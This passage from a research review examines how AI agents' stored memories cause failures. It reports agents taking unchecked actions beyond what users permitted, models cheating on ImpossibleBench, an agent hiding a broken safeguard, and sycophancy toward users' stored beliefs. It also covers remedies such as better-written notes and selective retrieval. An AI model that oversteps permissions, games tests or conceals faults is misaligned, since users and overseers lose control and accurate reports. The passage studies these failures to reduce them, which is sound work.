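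Errors arose both when notes were written and when agents applied instructions. A separate model rated 93 per cent of 599 permission notes as broader than what the user had asked for. But agents also misapplied instructions when they could see the original context, since raw transcripts alone raised the rate of unchecked actions to between 10 and 60 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In the software experiment, most of the harm came from the notes, and Sonnet 5 hid the broken safeguard in under 1 per cent of attempts when it was given transcripts.

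Notes differ from transcripts in length and prominence as well as breadth, so this comparison does not show how much of the harm came from lost scope. The broadest notes also did not consistently lead to the most unsafe actions. Giving the same agents short notes with the correct scope would be a more direct test.

### One memory line, written twice

In most of these experiments, a preference or belief lost its scope, meaning the conditions under which it should affect the agent's work. Mem0 dropped the correction that came with a belief. The finance models answered a general question with a team's private formula, and Liang and colleagues' agents treated permission for one chore as permission for everything.

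The same could happen to the doctoral student from the earlier examples. Suppose she is cutting a workshop abstract to 150 words, and the agent warns her that it overstates a result. She replies, "Leave the caveat out here. My poster explains it." A badly written memory would be:

"Preference: no caveats in abstracts."

A better one would be:

"The user left one caveat out of the 150-word workshop abstract of 3 March because her poster explains it. This is not a general rule about caveats. The assistant should still warn her about overstated results."

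If only two of her next 20 abstracts come with a poster, the first line covers 18 abstracts that her reason doesn't apply to. The second line records the occasion and her reason, and keeps her choice of wording separate from the agent's judgment of her claims. But it is longer, and if she does dislike caveats everywhere, she will have to repeat herself. The agent could avoid some of this repetition by asking whether the rule should apply more widely, as PAHF does when it is unsure.

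### Which models resist

No model resisted in every experiment. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on PersistBench, 4 per cent for leakage and 59 per cent for sycophancy, but it failed to fully use helpful memories in 23 per cent of cases. It also lost 38 points on FinanceBench and switched to the user's view on 41 per cent of moral dilemmas with Mem0. Fable 5 cheated hardly more with notes than without them, but after users had asked for rigour, it claimed to find flaws in 54 per cent of sound arguments.

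More capable models were not reliably safer. On ImpossibleBench, memory raised cheating by 4 points for Sonnet 4.6, 16 for Sonnet 5, 19 for Opus 4.7 and 45 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5, the strongest of the five, did not follow this pattern. Pulipaka and colleagues found no consistent benefit from larger models or from models that reason before answering.

The studies disagree about whether short notes do more harm than full conversations. Notes were worse for all five of Bensal and colleagues' models and three of Jain and colleagues' five, but Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable only with full conversations. In Liang and colleagues' study, when the agent was working through a batch of decisions that the user had already reviewed, transcripts did as much harm as notes for three of five models, perhaps because the earlier approval seemed to apply directly.

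The results also conflict on whether more elaborate memory systems do worse. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that more sophisticated systems tend to over-personalize more. But Zep, which links memories in a graph, did better on the moral dilemmas than Mem0, which stores plain snippets. The results may depend more on what a system stores than on how complex it is.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. Bensal and colleagues used multiple-choice science questions with one right answer, while PersistBench scored free-form answers to cases chosen for their difficulty. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) falls between the two, with misleading memories placed before factual questions raising DeepSeek-V4-Flash's sycophancy rate from 24.3 to 52.3 per cent.

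### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to write better memories. Bensal and colleagues included the assistant's replies in what Mem0 processed, which lowered its sycophancy rate on moral questions from 41.0 to 20.3 per cent. Replacing the snippets with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation lowered the rate to 12.8 per cent. Neither change made the system worse at recalling facts from long conversations. Summaries of very different lengths produced similar rates, so shortening alone was not the problem.

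Both fixes have flaws. The first often recorded the assistant's correction as the user's own opinion, so the memory described a person with contradictory beliefs. The summaries could not incorporate later information, and the researchers expect them to get worse as a user's history grows. A third method, adding a warning to the prompt that memories may contain misconceptions, reduced sycophancy less, to 26.5 per cent, and slightly reduced recall.

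Selective retrieval controls which stored memories reach the model, without changing the memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only memories whose similarity to the question met a threshold. The strictest threshold eliminated leakage and cut sycophancy failures from 88 to 14 per cent, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20 to 97 per cent.

They also had a second language model choose the relevant memories. Leakage fell from 50 to 31 per cent, but sycophancy hardly changed, probably because a mistaken belief is often highly relevant to the question. If the student is convinced that her method beats every rival, a good filter will retrieve that note when she asks whether it does. The filter can keep irrelevant memories, such as her favourite novel, out of the answer, but it doesn't stop the model from treating her belief as evidence.

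The same study tested an automatically optimized prompt with instructions to separate relevant from irrelevant memories and never treat a user's beliefs as facts. This prompt balanced safety and usefulness better than an instruction to ignore memories by default.

Zhao and colleagues labelled the misleading notes with a reliability score of 0.05 out of 1. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on FinanceBench from 55 to 83 per cent but did not help the small GPT-5-Nano. The researchers already knew which notes were misleading, whereas a deployed system would have to identify them itself. When another language model removed biased notes instead, Opus recovered only to 71 per cent.

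Forgetting old notes helps with facts that go out of date, the stale-memory problem discussed with PAHF. Zep attaches dates to facts and marks those that later information contradicts, which may preserve some corrections. But a note can omit the limits on what it covers from the day the agent writes it. An expiry date would not have stopped the agent from treating the permission to delete old files as covering payments the next morning.

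The effect of a user's own retraction on Mem0 suggests that user review could work well against false beliefs, but it may work less well against notes that have lost their original scope. A user who is tired of confirmation requests might approve the note "do not ask for confirmation" without realizing that it also covers payments. An interface could instead show two or three situations in which the note would apply and ask which ones the user meant. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) calls for testing filters on what agents store and measuring both safety and how much useful personalization survives.

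### Moving a preference into the weights

Training the student's preference into an adapter would remove the badly written line, but it would not restore the missing information about when the preference applies. The training pair would not include her reason, as with her deleted opening sentence. The model could learn the preference's limits from contrasting examples, such as journal abstracts in which she kept the caveat, but one person might take months to supply enough of them.

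None of the four sets of experiments compares storing a preference in a note with training the same preference into an adapter, so the evidence is indirect. Training can make a model sycophantic, as the GPT-4o update showed. Its effects can also generalize too far. Liang and colleagues cite research by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) in which training on a narrow task made language models broadly misaligned. Zhao and colleagues used LoRA to train a small model to resist misleading notes. Its accuracy with such notes in the prompt rose only from 36 to 38 per cent, but they tried just one short training run.

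Stored notes can be hard to inspect. Researchers have found that users have less control over what chatbots store about them than companies promised, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Willison (2026) quotes a prompt that Anthropic offers to people switching from another assistant, who can use it to request a list of every memory that assistant holds. The reply is generated text, so it may omit or misstate what is in the files. Even a complete list would not predict behaviour, because agents also misapply correctly worded notes.

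An adapter has no list of what it has learned, so the operator can test it only by its effects, for example by running Liang and colleagues' high-stakes tasks with the adapter on and off. If the adapter raised the rate of unchecked actions from 1 to 40 per cent, the operator would know that it had learned something dangerous, but not from which session. To remove that lesson and keep the rest, the operator would have to find the session and retrain the adapter without it.
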